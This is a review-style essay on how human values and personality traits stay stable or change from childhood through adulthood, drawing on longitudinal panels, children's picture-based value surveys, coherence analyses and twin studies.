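Researchers had usually studied one value at a time. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (2009), Bardi, Lee and colleagues asked whether a person's values change together, in the pattern of Schwartz's circle. They expected this because caring more about two opposing values creates inner conflict. Someone who comes to care more about both conformity and self-direction, for example, will feel torn whenever a boss asks for something objectionable, and repeated conflicts should eventually lead that person to care less about one of the two values.

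"The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change" (Bardi et al., 2009) reports on four groups tested twice: 811 pupils in and around Germany over nine months, 129 British students over a year, another 119 British students over three months, and 135 Australian adults over two years. The researchers calculated how much each of a person's values had changed and mapped which changes went together. In all four groups, the map looked much like Schwartz's circle of values, which places compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. People who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about its opposites.

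The fit was imperfect. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in three of the four groups. Among the students tested after three months, changes in hedonism and stimulation correlated at −.26, although these values are neighbours on the circle. Its two main dimensions explained only 33% to 36% of the variance in people's changes, so most of the change was either specific to one value or random.

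The scoring can't explain why the changes line up in a circle. In three of the groups, the researchers used relative scores, so a person's changes had to add up to roughly zero. With ten values that vary equally, this forces the average correlation between changes to be −1/9, or −.11, but it affects neighbouring values as much as opposite ones.

Researchers also can't tell a lasting change from a temporary one with only two measurements. Bardi and colleagues mention a study in which people valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but later valued it only as much as they had before. To find out whether adults' values change permanently, researchers need to measure the same people many times over a long period.

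### Twelve years in the Netherlands

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016), one of the first large studies of this kind, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their value priorities were highly stable, although the stability of women's conservation values peaked at 50 and then declined. Older people cared more about self-transcendence and conservation, and younger people more about self-enhancement and openness to change. Three years is too short to show whether the younger people would come to resemble the older ones.

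*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used data from 1,599 members of a Dutch panel who rated the same values seven times between 2008 and 2020. On average, scores on a value correlated at .44 over the full twelve years, so someone who started in the upper half had about a 65% chance of being there at the end. Self-direction was the most stable value, at .48, and power the least, at .38.

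The youngest people changed most. The average correlation was .34 among millennials, who were about 21 at the start, and .47 among baby boomers, who were about 54. Profile stability averaged .48 for millennials and .64 for baby boomers, though part of that stability reflects preferences that most Dutch people share.

The next table gives the estimated average change over the twelve years, in points on a seven-point scale. The figures, calculated from growth rates published by Leijen and colleagues, are for women without higher education. The rates differed slightly for men and for more educated people.

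| Value | Millennials (about 21 in 2008) | Generation X (about 37) | Baby boomers (about 54) | Silent generation (about 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Power | −0.43 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Security | +0.36 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Universalism | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Self-direction | +0.20 | +0.11 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Benevolence | +0.14 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

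Change slowed with age for nearly every value and was close to zero in the oldest group. Hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change significantly in any generation. Security and self-direction both rose among millennials, which fits Schwartz's circle of values poorly because the two lie on opposite sides of it.

The figures for millennials should be treated with some caution because the study included only 106 of them. Stimulation and power, the two values that fell most, were each measured with a single question (how important people found "an exciting life" and "social recognition", respectively). The study also left out everyone who missed a round. Only 24% of the people who answered in 2008 remained, and they were older and slightly better educated than the original group.

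*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reanalysed the panel without that restriction. It included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who answered about three times on average, and used data only up to 2019 to avoid effects of the pandemic. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no significant change on average.

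These rates amount to between 0.08 and 0.21 standard deviations per decade, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for the Big Five traits in Wright and colleagues' panels. The average importance of some values may therefore change at least as fast as the average level of a trait.

In both Dutch analyses, stimulation fell fastest in young adults and hardly changed in old age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found the same for achievement. But benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, and universalism rose at about the same rate at every age. The rise in universalism could mean that people care more about it as they get older, or that something in Dutch society between 2008 and 2019 affected everyone. The researchers adjusted for economic growth and unemployment, but not for events such as wars or terrorist attacks.

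Their results also differ on self-direction, which rose among younger people in the first analysis and stayed level in the second. Leijen and colleagues counted the question about "freedom" as self-direction and the one about "wisdom" as universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. If freedom became more important to people, the first team would have recorded a rise in self-direction and the second a rise in universalism. This could explain part of the difference, though neither team tested it.

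### From the twenties to the forties in Germany

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, combined two German panels. The first followed 242 mostly highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from about age 28 in 1999 to about 46 in 2017. The second was the German Socio-Economic Panel, from which they took 7,833 people born between 1966 and 1978. Its value questions ran from 1990 to 2016, as these people aged from about 21 to about 45, but only 22% of them answered across the whole period.

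This table shows the average changes, in standard deviations, calculated from the estimated averages and the spread of people's scores in the first year.

| Group of values | Peace activists, 28 to 46 | General population without higher education, 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.19 | +0.31 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.73 |
| Openness to change | 0.00, after a dip in the thirties | −0.73 |

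In the general population, most of the change in values happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, and it had largely levelled off by the late forties. The values of people with higher education changed in the same directions. The shifts were substantial, comparable to the change in many personality traits over a lifetime.

The national panel measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy relationship and to have children. Most people start families between 21 and 45, so a rise on those questions is expected and is little evidence of greater respect for tradition or social order. The activists answered questions on social order, politeness and tradition, and their conservation scores rose too. Their scores are better evidence of a general shift towards conservation, although a small group of committed activists isn't representative of the country.

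In the national panel, people's rankings also became more stable with age. Scores for the four groups of values correlated at .35 to .55 between the ages of 21 and 23, and at .56 to .72 between 42 and 46, even though the second interval was twice as long. Among the activists, rankings on openness to change became more stable, but rankings on conservation and self-transcendence became less stable as they entered their forties. Only about 170 people answered in each pair of rounds, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

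### What a comparison of different ages can add

Large panels can usually ask only a few questions about each value. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) looked at narrower values in 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken an online quiz that matched them with *Star Wars* characters. It compared age differences in the four broad groups of values, the ten basic values and the 20 individual questions.

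At the broadest level, older people cared more about conservation and less about openness to change, as in most earlier studies. But the narrower values within each broad group did not all vary with age in the same way. Hedonism was clearly lower at older ages, while self-direction and stimulation, the other two values that Gvirtz and colleagues counted under openness, stayed mostly level. Within self-enhancement, wanting to be successful was more typical of younger people, while wanting to be a leader was more typical of older people with otherwise similar answers.

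To show how much information about age each level contains, the researchers used statistical models to predict which of two randomly chosen people was older. The predictions were correct about 56% of the time with the four broad groups, 60% with the ten values and 62% with the single questions. Accuracy reached 70% only when the two people were more than 20 years apart. A person's values are therefore only a weak clue to their age.

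Everyone in this study answered once, so it can't distinguish ageing from differences between generations. In the Dutch panel, millennials cared more about hedonism than older generations did, but Leijen and colleagues found no significant change in hedonism over twelve years. If that is right, today's older people may care less about pleasure because of when they were born. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that hedonism rose slightly within the same people, which also doesn't support the idea that it declines with age. Stimulation did decline among younger adults in the Dutch panel, but this decline hardly appears in the quiz data.

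### Are values as stable as traits?

The best comparisons measure values and personality traits in the same people over the same period. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) did this in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, surveying 864 Americans aged 18 to 63 up to four times at yearly intervals. Their eight value scales covered how far people put their own interests before those of a wider community. Lake and colleagues measured 20 narrow values and 15 narrow traits in Australian adults twice, two years apart.

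| Study | Interval | Correlations for values | Correlations for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalmayer and colleagues | 1 year | .69 to .82 | .76 to .88 |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | 3 years | .54 to .75 | .68 to .84 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2 years | .55 on average | .75 on average |

In both studies people kept their rank on traits somewhat better than on values, the opposite of Jin's conclusion. None of these figures is corrected for measurement error, which could account for the whole gap. In the Australian study, each trait score came from four questions, while each value score came from five choices that all used the same short description. If the reliability was .60 for the values and .80 for the traits, the true correlations would be nearly equal, at .92 and .94.

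A comparison with studies of young adults shows how much the questionnaire matters. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues measured 270 people in their twenties three times with one of Schwartz's questionnaires. The average correlation was .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. The Dutch panel, which adapted Rokeach's list to fit Schwartz's values, found a correlation of only about .54 over a single year for adults of all ages. Dutch adults are unlikely to change more in one year than people in their twenties do in four.

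The Dutch data allow a rough correction with Conley's formula. Correlations averaged .54 over one year and .44 over twelve, and their ratio reflects the eleven years in between:

annual stability = (.44 / .54)^(1/11) ≈ .98

This is the same as Conley's estimate for extraversion and neuroticism. It implies a reliability of about .55 and a true twelve-year correlation of about .80. A person who was truly in the upper half on a value would have about an 80% chance of still being there, compared with 65% before the correction. The calculation assumes a constant rate of change, treats passing moods as error, and covers only people who stayed in the panel. Even so, it suggests that values and traits are about equally stable in adults once measurement error is removed.

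In Thalmayer and colleagues' study, average values also shifted slowly towards greater concern for others. Unmitigated self-interest, the view that personal gain and pleasure matter most, declined by 0.19 standard deviations per decade. Stability differed between age groups for five of the eight scales, but for most of them it didn't rise steadily from the twenties to the fifties.

### Does a more important value last longer?

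A single correlation for everyone may hide differences between people who care a lot about a value and people who hardly care about it. Lake and colleagues looked for such differences in 2,875 Australians who ranked their values twice, two years apart, and in the 2,424 of them who also took the trait test both times.

They used quantile correlations. Imagine a graph with each person's first score on the horizontal axis and second score on the vertical axis. An ordinary regression line passes through the average second score at each first score. Quantile regression instead draws a line with a chosen share of the people below it, such as 80%, so that the line follows the upper part of the cloud of points. The researchers draw one such line to predict the second score from the first and another to predict the first from the second, and then combine their slopes:

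quantile correlation = √(slope of second score on first × slope of first score on second)

If the lines are ordinary regression lines, this gives the usual correlation. If a trait or value is equally stable at all levels, the figure should be similar at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The table shows selected results, with simple averages in the last two rows.

| | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
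|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources (value) | .25 | .53 | .92 |
| Tradition (value) | .37 | .68 | .90 |
| Caring for people close to oneself (value) | .50 | .59 | .50 |
| Sociability (trait) | .83 | .93 | .85 |
| Being organised (trait) | .88 | .91 | .65 |
| **All 20 values** | **.35** | **.60** | **.73** |
| **All 15 traits** | **.77** | **.83** | **.73** |

Of the 20 values, 17 were more stable among people who considered them more important. Traits showed no such rise and were often slightly less stable at the extremes. Lake and colleagues conclude that highly important values are about as stable as traits. They suggest that people act on these values more often, and that doing so strengthens the values further. On this view, someone devoted to tradition will probably still be devoted to it two years later, while someone who cares little about it may come to value it more or less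 as their circumstances change.

The clearest exceptions were benevolence and security, the most important values to the group as a whole. Lake and colleagues think social norms lead everyone to act on these values, whether or not they personally care about them. The percentiles compare people with one another, so the study doesn't show directly that the values a person ranks highest are the ones that last. Someone at the 80th percentile for power cares more about it than most people do, but may still care more about benevolence.

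The scoring may also have contributed to the pattern. A value's score was based on how often a person chose it as most important relative to how often they chose it as least important. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, with 1 as the neutral point, so there was four times as much room above neutral as below it. This stretches the high scores and makes the cloud of points fan out towards the top, with a steep upper edge and a flat lower edge. That shape raises the quantile correlation at high percentiles even if people with high scores change just as much as others. Lake and colleagues found similar patterns in an additional analysis using ordinary rating scales, but a full repeat with a different scoring method would be more convincing.

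### Settled dispositions or continual updating?

Sociologists have studied the same problem in terms of "personal culture", which includes attitudes, beliefs and habits as well as values. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared two models of how people's answers to the same question vary over the years.

In the settled dispositions model, people form a lasting outlook early in life, and their answer to a survey question reflects that outlook plus some temporary influence. In the active updating model, people revise their views in response to new experiences and keep the revised view until something else changes it. Suppose a woman hears about a burglary nearby and tells an interviewer that courts should be harsher. By the next interview, she will probably have returned to her usual opinion if her disposition is settled, but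 if she has updated her view, she will still hold the harsher opinion unless something else has changed it.

Three interviews are enough to compare the models. Suppose that answers in consecutive interviews correlate at .60 and that there is no measurement error apart from the temporary influences in the first model.

| Prediction | Settled dispositions | Active updating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and third answers | .60 | .36 |
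| Weight of the second answer in predicting the third | .38 | .60 |
| Weight of the first answer in predicting the third | .38 | 0 |

If people have settled dispositions, their first and second answers are equally good evidence of their permanent outlook, so both help predict the third. If they instead update their views, the second answer already reflects everything that has lasted from the first, so the first adds nothing to the prediction.

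Kiley and Vaisey applied a model that combines settled dispositions and active updating to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The results were complex, but they found them somewhat more consistent with settled dispositions.

Measurement error makes this test harder to interpret. If people sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly, their second answer imperfectly records what they thought at the time. The first answer then helps to predict the third even if everyone is updating, because it adds information about what people thought when they gave the second. Over a few years, slow updating with a lot of measurement error can therefore look much like a settled disposition.

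The Dutch value data show the problem over a longer period. The average correlations between successive rounds, one to three years apart, were between .52 and .55. If people simply updated their values and answered without error, the correlation over all six steps would be the product of these figures, about .02. If their dispositions were completely settled, it would stay at about .53. The actual correlation was .44, much closer to the settled model. But the corrected estimate of .98 for annual stability also fits these figures well, and it implies that people's true rankings keep changing slowly.

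Longer panels are better at detecting slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and a model that allows for both early imprinting and later adaptation. It found lasting change in adulthood, including after major life transitions, but this change was small compared with the stable differences between people. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers reached conflicting conclusions partly because they asked whether people change instead of how much. A newer version of that paper describes a growing agreement that most elements of personal culture have low rates of lasting change in adults, although some people change substantially.

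In the German and Dutch panels, roughly half of the variation in value scores came from differences between one person's answers in different years. Smallenbroek and colleagues treat this as evidence that adults' values keep developing, but people with fixed values would also produce such variation if their moods or their reading of the questions varied. Differences in people's steady upward or downward trends explained only about 3% to 10% of the variation in the German panels and 1% to 2% in the Dutch one. Real change could be greater, because these trends miss changes that happen suddenly or reverse direction, but much less than half of the variation has been identified as lasting change.

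Even strong evidence that adults have settled dispositions wouldn't show when those dispositions formed. A woman who gives the same answers at 30, 32 and 34 may have held her views since she was eight or since she was 25. The Dutch millennials' value priorities correlated at only .34 over twelve years, which suggests that many people's priorities are still shifting in their early twenties. An adult's stable values may therefore have formed long after childhood.

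## How values form and settle between ages 6 and 18

To find out when values form, psychologists have to ask children about theirs, and until about 2010 they had no good way to ask the youngest. Schwartz's usual questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two, such as a woman who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally, and asks respondents how much they resemble each person. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, Döring, Schwartz and colleagues consider it unsuitable for children under about ten because it requires good reading skills and some ability to think abstractly about personality.

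### Asking a seven-year-old

The Picture-Based Value Survey for Children, which Anna Döring and others introduced in 2010, has 20 pictures, two for each of Schwartz's ten values. In each picture the main character does something that expresses the value, and a short caption names the goal. Children think about how they would like to be in life and sort the pictures by importance into a fixed number of places, so they can't put everything at the top. In a classroom, an assistant shows each picture on a large poster and reads the caption aloud. The pictures also have to suit the country, so for Bulgaria the researchers changed a church scene to show an Orthodox church.

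*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated version for children as young as five. The children watch 21 sets of five short clips and pick the clips most and least like them in each set. Lake and colleagues used nearly the same method with Australian adults and written values.

A child who can sort pictures may still not understand a value as an adult does. Döring, Daniel and Knafo-Noam (2015) open *Value Development from Middle Childhood to Early Adulthood* with a girl of six and a half whose father tells her that love is the most important thing. She corrects him, saying everybody knows that fun comes first and then love, and gives the same order when he asks what she herself thinks. It's hard to tell whether she is describing her own goal or what she takes to be a fact about the world. For *Children's understanding of values as mental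 concepts*, Misgav, Chomsky and Daniel interviewed 299 children at about age seven and again about eight months later. At the second interview, more of the children saw values as something in a person's mind.

Children's answers about their values have some connection with their behaviour. In *Personal values and sustained attention as predictors of children's helping behavior*, Misgav, Shachnai and colleagues observed 162 children aged eight and nine. Those who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement helped more than the others.

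### Checking the answers against the circle

If children sorted the pictures more or less at random, their answers would not fit Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values. One way to check the fit is to test whether children who care more than others about one value also care more about its neighbours on the circle and less about its opposites. Döring and colleagues did this with 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries and found the same broad oppositions as in adults.

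The other check concerns a single child's answers. A method called unfolding analysis draws a map with a point for each value and a point for each child, and places each child as close as possible to the values that child rates highest. On a circular map, a child who cares most about tradition will be near tradition, with conformity close by and stimulation far away. But if a child rates conformity and self-direction highest and their neighbours, tradition and stimulation, lowest, no point on the map is close to the first pair and far from the second, so the map will fit that child badly. The alienation coefficient, or K, measures this misfit. A high K means that the child's values are incoherent by the standard of the map.

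Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch (2022), in *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, applied this method to 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 in 12 countries. The misfit of the whole map was .263, compared with an average of .336 when they shuffled each child's answers. The children were clearly not answering at random, but the misfit was only about a fifth lower than if they had been.

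Coherence peaked at ages 9 and 10. The team found the same pattern when they followed 629 Polish children for two years. Coherence rose in those who started at seven, stayed about the same in those who started at eight or nine, and fell in those who started at ten. The changes were small, and 28% of the data were missing by the last round. The researchers suggest that children approaching adolescence begin to want more independence before they start to care less about safety and obedience, so for a while they give high priority to conflicting values.

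### From 7 to 12

The Polish children came from a larger group of 801, aged 7 to 11 at the start, whom Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016) describe in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*. The children sorted the pictures three times, a year apart. Their value priorities were moderately stable, and more so among the older children. On average, conservation became less important and openness to change more important. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement moved in opposite directions, and each changed direction twice.

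In *Middle childhood development in personal values*, Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky followed 298 children in four yearly rounds from about age seven. Here too openness rose and conservation fell, but self-enhancement declined steadily. The children's rankings relative to one another became more stable with age and were less stable over longer intervals. The drop over longer intervals means that some of their values must have changed, since measurement error alone would lower the correlation equally at every interval. The rise with age is harder to interpret, because older children may understand the task better.

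For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave 382 pupils in Italy the adult questionnaire six times in two years, starting at age ten. Both openness to change and self-enhancement rose. Across the studies, children come to care more about independence and excitement between about 7 and 12, but the findings on success and power are less consistent.

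### From 14 to 18

Some figures for teenagers can be compared with those for adults. *Value Development during Adolescence* (Daniel and Benish-Weisman, 2018) followed 520 Jewish and Arab pupils in northern Israel through four yearly rounds. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 465 Italian students, three-quarters of them boys, four times over three years. The table also includes a much longer study of gifted pupils, *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values* (Lubinski and colleagues, 1996). The correlations are averages across all the values measured, except for the Italian study, where they are given as a range.

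| Group | Average ages | Interval | Correlation | Chance of staying in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish Israelis | 13.8 and 14.6 | 1 year | .46 | 65% |
| Jewish Israelis | 14.6 and 15.7 | 1 year | .54 | 68% |
| Jewish Israelis | 15.7 and 16.4 | 1 year | .59 | 70% |
| Jewish Israelis | 13.8 and 16.4 | 3 years | .38 | 62% |
| Arab Israelis | 13.8 and 14.6 | 1 year | .29 | 59% |
| Arab Israelis | 14.6 and 15.7 | 1 year | .31 | 60% |
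| Arab Israelis | 15.7 and 16.4 | 1 year | .34 | 61% |
| Arab Israelis | 13.8 and 16.4 | 3 years | .25 | 58% |
| Italian students | 15 and 18 | 3 years | .30 to .56, depending on the value | 60% to 69% |
| Gifted pupils | 13 and 33 | 20 years | .37 | 62% |

Among the Jewish pupils, the correlation over one year rose from .46 to .59. Better measurement could explain part of this rise, because the average reliability of the ten value scores increased from .65 in the first round to .74 in the last. But the correlation still rises after correction for reliability, from about .70 to .83. Among the Arab pupils, the corrected correlation is much lower and hardly rises, from about .44 to .48. Daniel and Benish-Weisman suggest that minority pupils take longer to commit to values because they move between settings that stress different ones. The Arab pupils may also have answered less consistently,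 in which case the correction is too small for them, because the published reliabilities are for both groups together.

Some values were more stable than others. Over three years, pupils' rankings on power correlated at .51 among the Jewish pupils and .38 among the Arab pupils, the highest figures in each group. Benevolence was among the least stable, at .26 and .17. These low correlations may not reflect large changes in how much pupils valued benevolence. Nearly all of them rated it highly, and their scores were only half as spread out as those for power, so even a small change or error could move a pupil a long way up or down the ranking.

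Personality traits are not obviously more stable than values at this age. In the study of Spanish pupils, conscientiousness at age 12 correlated at .45 with conscientiousness at 15, which is within the range of correlations for the Italian students' values.

Vecchione and colleagues also compared each student's whole pattern of values over the three years. Profile stability averaged .66, and was still .45 after they removed what the students had in common. The teenagers therefore kept a good deal of what distinguished their priorities from their peers', at least until 18.

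The Israeli pupils' average order of values was almost the same in every round, with correlations of at least .95, but it was quite different from the general population's. Its correlations with the order in a national survey of people aged 15 and over were only .41 to .54 for the Jewish pupils and .34 to .43 for the Arab pupils. Hedonism came first among the Jewish teenagers in all four rounds but seventh of ten values in the Jewish population. The Arab teenagers cared much more about stimulation than Arab adults did, and less about tradition.

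Over the three years, these teenagers came to value tradition slightly less on average and power more, the opposite of what adult panels generally find. If they are to develop priorities like those of today's adults, most of the change has to come after 17. This generation may instead keep its own priorities.

### Do incoherent values change more?

Daniel, Bardi and colleagues reasoned that young people who give equal weight to conflicting values should be more likely to change them later. They tested this with 7,126 children and teenagers in 13 groups from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The groups' average ages at the start ranged from about 6 to 15, and each group answered between two and six times.

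The team first calculated K, the misfit between each young person's answers and the map, once using a map drawn from the answers of that person's own group and once using Schwartz's theoretical circle. They measured how much the person's values changed afterwards by either the largest change in any of the ten values or the variance of all ten changes. They did not use an ordinary average because rises in some values tend to cancel falls in others.

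Of the 88 correlations between incoherence and later change, 80 were positive and statistically significant, and two were negative. This table shows the pooled results.

| Map used to score incoherence | Correlation with later change | Chance that someone in the less coherent half is in the half that changes more |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own map | .29 to .40 | 59% to 63% |
| Schwartz's theoretical circle | .15 to .20 | 55% to 56% |

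Incoherence in young people's values accounts for between 2% and 16% of the differences in how much those values changed. The strength of this link varied considerably between groups but little with age. A seven-year-old with incoherent values was about as likely to change as a fifteen-year-old with incoherent values.

Daniel and colleagues think that young people may change their values to relieve an inner conflict, or may gradually take on the more coherent values of those around them. They also point out that incoherence could itself result from an earlier change. For instance, a girl who has begun to care more about independence may not yet care less about obedience.

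Careless answering could also explain the link. Suppose a boy's real values never change, but he sorts some of the pictures without thinking. His first answers will fit the map badly, and when he answers again he will make different mistakes, which the researchers will record as a large change. The first answers are used to calculate both the incoherence score and the change score, so any error in them raises both. Consistent with this, the correlations were somewhat higher when the team measured change as the difference between the first two rounds (.20 to .40) than when they fitted a trend to three or more rounds (.15 to .29), which is less sensitive to one bad set of answers. But the two analyses didn't cover exactly the same groups, and a boy who is careless every time would distort both. The evidence would be stronger if the incoherent children's later values were also more coherent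 and lasted longer.

### From childhood to adulthood

None of these studies followed young children into adulthood. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues invited every researcher they knew of who had published repeated measurements of children's or teenagers' values, but none of the 13 groups they assembled had been followed for more than about three years. There appears to be no published study that measured people's values before age 13 and again well into adulthood.

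Lubinski and colleagues gave 203 pupils in the top 1% of intellectual ability a questionnaire on six kinds of values (theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious) at age 13 and again at 33. The correlations between scores at the two ages averaged .37. The dominant value at 33 was the same as at 13, or closely related to it, more often than chance would predict.

This is moderate stability over a long time, but the group was highly unusual. Gender may also have contributed to the stability. Theoretical, economic and political values tended to go together in males, and aesthetic, social and religious values in females. If the correlations include both sexes, a lasting difference between males and females would produce some stability even if nobody kept their rank within their own sex.

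For everyone else, any claim that values last from childhood to middle age depends on linking short studies of different people. The simplest way to link them is to assume that change accumulates, as in Conley's formula, and multiply the correlations for successive periods. The next table shows the results for ages 7 to 40, with measurement error removed.

| Ages | Correlation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
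| 7 to 14 | .08 to .25 | assumed yearly rate of .70 to .82, taken from the Jewish Israelis after 14 |
| 14 to 17 | .55 | Jewish Israelis, corrected for reliability |
| 17 to 24 | .70 | assumed yearly rate of .95 |
| 24 to 32 | .83 | study of people in their twenties by Vecchione and colleagues, with an assumed reliability of .80 |
| 32 to 40 | .85 | yearly rate of .98 estimated from the Dutch panel |
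| **7 to 40** | **.02 to .07** | product of the above |

The rates for 14 of the 33 years are assumed, and those for the other 19 come from three different groups of people. The rate for ages 7 to 14 is probably too high, since younger children's values are less stable than teenagers'. Even with that rate, the result is close to zero. A child in the upper half on some value at 7 would have a 51% or 52% chance of being there at 40.

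However, multiplying may be the wrong way to combine the studies. The same method predicts a true correlation of only .22 to .26 between ages 13 and 33, and measurement error should make the observed correlation even lower, but Lubinski and colleagues found .37. Their gifted pupils may have been more stable than most people, or the questionnaire may have measured something closer to lasting interests. The correlation for values may also level off above zero, as it does for traits in Fraley and Roberts's model. In that case, a seven-year-old's values might predict later values better than the table suggests, but a three-year study is too short to show this.

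Researchers could now survey the Polish children again as adults. The children first sorted their pictures in 2010, so the youngest are about 23 and the oldest about 27. They would have to take an adult questionnaire this time, and results from different measures at different ages are hard to compare. But the fifth-graders in Döring and colleagues' six-country study took both the picture survey and the adult questionnaire, and their answers could help link the two.

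## Why early dispositions last and what changes them

A retest correlation doesn't explain why people keep their rank on a trait. An anxious girl may become an anxious woman because of her genes, or because her surroundings keep making her anxious. Psychologists study twins to separate these causes. To find out what makes people change, they study major life events, therapy and training.

### Splitting stability with twins

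Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike on a trait than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. Doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations gives the trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* puts heritability at about 40% to 60% for the Big Five.

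The remaining differences come from two kinds of environment. As *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* explains, the shared environment makes children in the same family alike and includes their parents' income and style of upbringing. The non-shared environment consists of experiences particular to each child, such as an illness or a chance friendship.

Heritability at one age says little about stability, because different genes could matter at 5 and at 40. Researchers therefore correlate one twin's score at the first age with the other twin's score at the second. For identical twins, this correlation contains the whole genetic part of stability plus the shared-environment part. For fraternal twins, it contains only half of the genetic part plus the shared-environment part. This gives three equations:

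genetic part = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

shared-environment part = 2 × fraternal − identical

non-shared part = same person's retest correlation − identical

The table applies them to invented figures.

| | Ages 5 and 10 | Ages 40 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person at both ages | .35 | .70 |
| One identical twin at the first age, the other at the second | .30 | .38 |
| One fraternal twin at the first age, the other at the second | .15 | .19 |
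| **Genetic part of stability** | **.30** | **.38** |
| **Shared-environment part** | **0** | **0** |
| **Non-shared part** | **.05** | **.32** |

Stability doubles between the two columns. Genes contribute only .08 to the rise, and the non-shared environment contributes .27.

Suppose that heritability is .50 at ages 5 and 10 and .40 at ages 40 and 45, and that genes contribute .30 to the correlation between the two childhood scores and .38 to the correlation between the two adult scores. Dividing each contribution by the heritability shows how much the genetic influences at the two ages overlap. The result is .60 for the children and .95 for the adults. Genetic influences can therefore become more stable even while genes account for less of the difference between people.

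The example follows the pattern that Briley and Tucker-Drob found in 2014, when they pooled longitudinal studies of twins and other siblings. The genetic part of stability was moderate and changed little with age, while the environmental part grew from almost nothing in early childhood to moderate in adulthood. The limited stability of small children is therefore mainly genetic, and most of the later rise that Roberts and DelVecchio had found comes from the environment.

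Genetic influences on behavior in early childhood can last into adolescence. *Developmentally dynamic genome* studied conduct problems in 10,038 pairs of twins between the ages of 4 and 16. Genetic influences already present at 4 explained 14% of the differences in conduct problems at 16. Assuming a heritability of .60 at age 4, these influences alone would produce a correlation of √(.60 × .14), or .29, between the two ages. But more than half of the genetic influence at 16 was new, so some genetic effects appear only later.

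The twin method has weaknesses. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the effect of that treatment may count as a genetic effect. If only one twin has a lasting habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way, that habit counts as an effect of the non-shared environment.

### Twins and values

Although parents might be expected to influence values more than traits, since they try to teach values, Twito and Knafo-Noam's 2020 review of twin studies concluded that genes contribute to people's values, along with experiences that twins in the same family don't share. Research on caring for others gives a similar result. According to *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, genes account for about half of the differences between adults in altruism, empathy and social responsibility, and most of the rest comes from the non-shared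 environment.

Parents may play a larger role in shaping social attitudes. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compared twins and their families on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and convention, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Parents passed on authoritarianism partly through the environment they created, but this influence was negligible for social dominance.

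Young adults also differed more from each other on these attitudes than adolescents did. For authoritarianism, the researchers found that environments shared by twins but not by other siblings, possibly including friends of the same age, had become more important. They had expected genes to explain the wider differences, on the theory that people increasingly choose surroundings that suit them.

These findings explain why people differ in their values or attitudes, but not why one person's values last. To explain that, researchers would need to measure twins' values repeatedly and apply the calculation above.

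### How surroundings preserve a disposition

People partly choose their surroundings. An outgoing student may take a job that involves meeting strangers, and the job then gives her daily practice in being outgoing. People's behavior also draws reactions that reinforce it. An irritable boy's classmates may avoid or provoke him, which gives him more reason to be irritable.

Lasting roles have a similar effect. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* describes how a job or a partnership brings expectations, with rewards for meeting them and penalties for failing. An accountant whose job requires care every day for thirty years has little occasion to become careless. The same process could change someone who enters a role that demands unfamiliar behaviour, because repeated behaviour can become a habit and spread to other situations.

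Choosing surroundings that suit a trait might strengthen the trait or keep it as it is. Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, compared these possibilities in Swedish twins from their mid-thirties to age 91. The idea that such surroundings keep a trait as it is generally fit the data better for neuroticism, extraversion and openness. This suggests that sociable people who seek company stay sociable but don't become more so.

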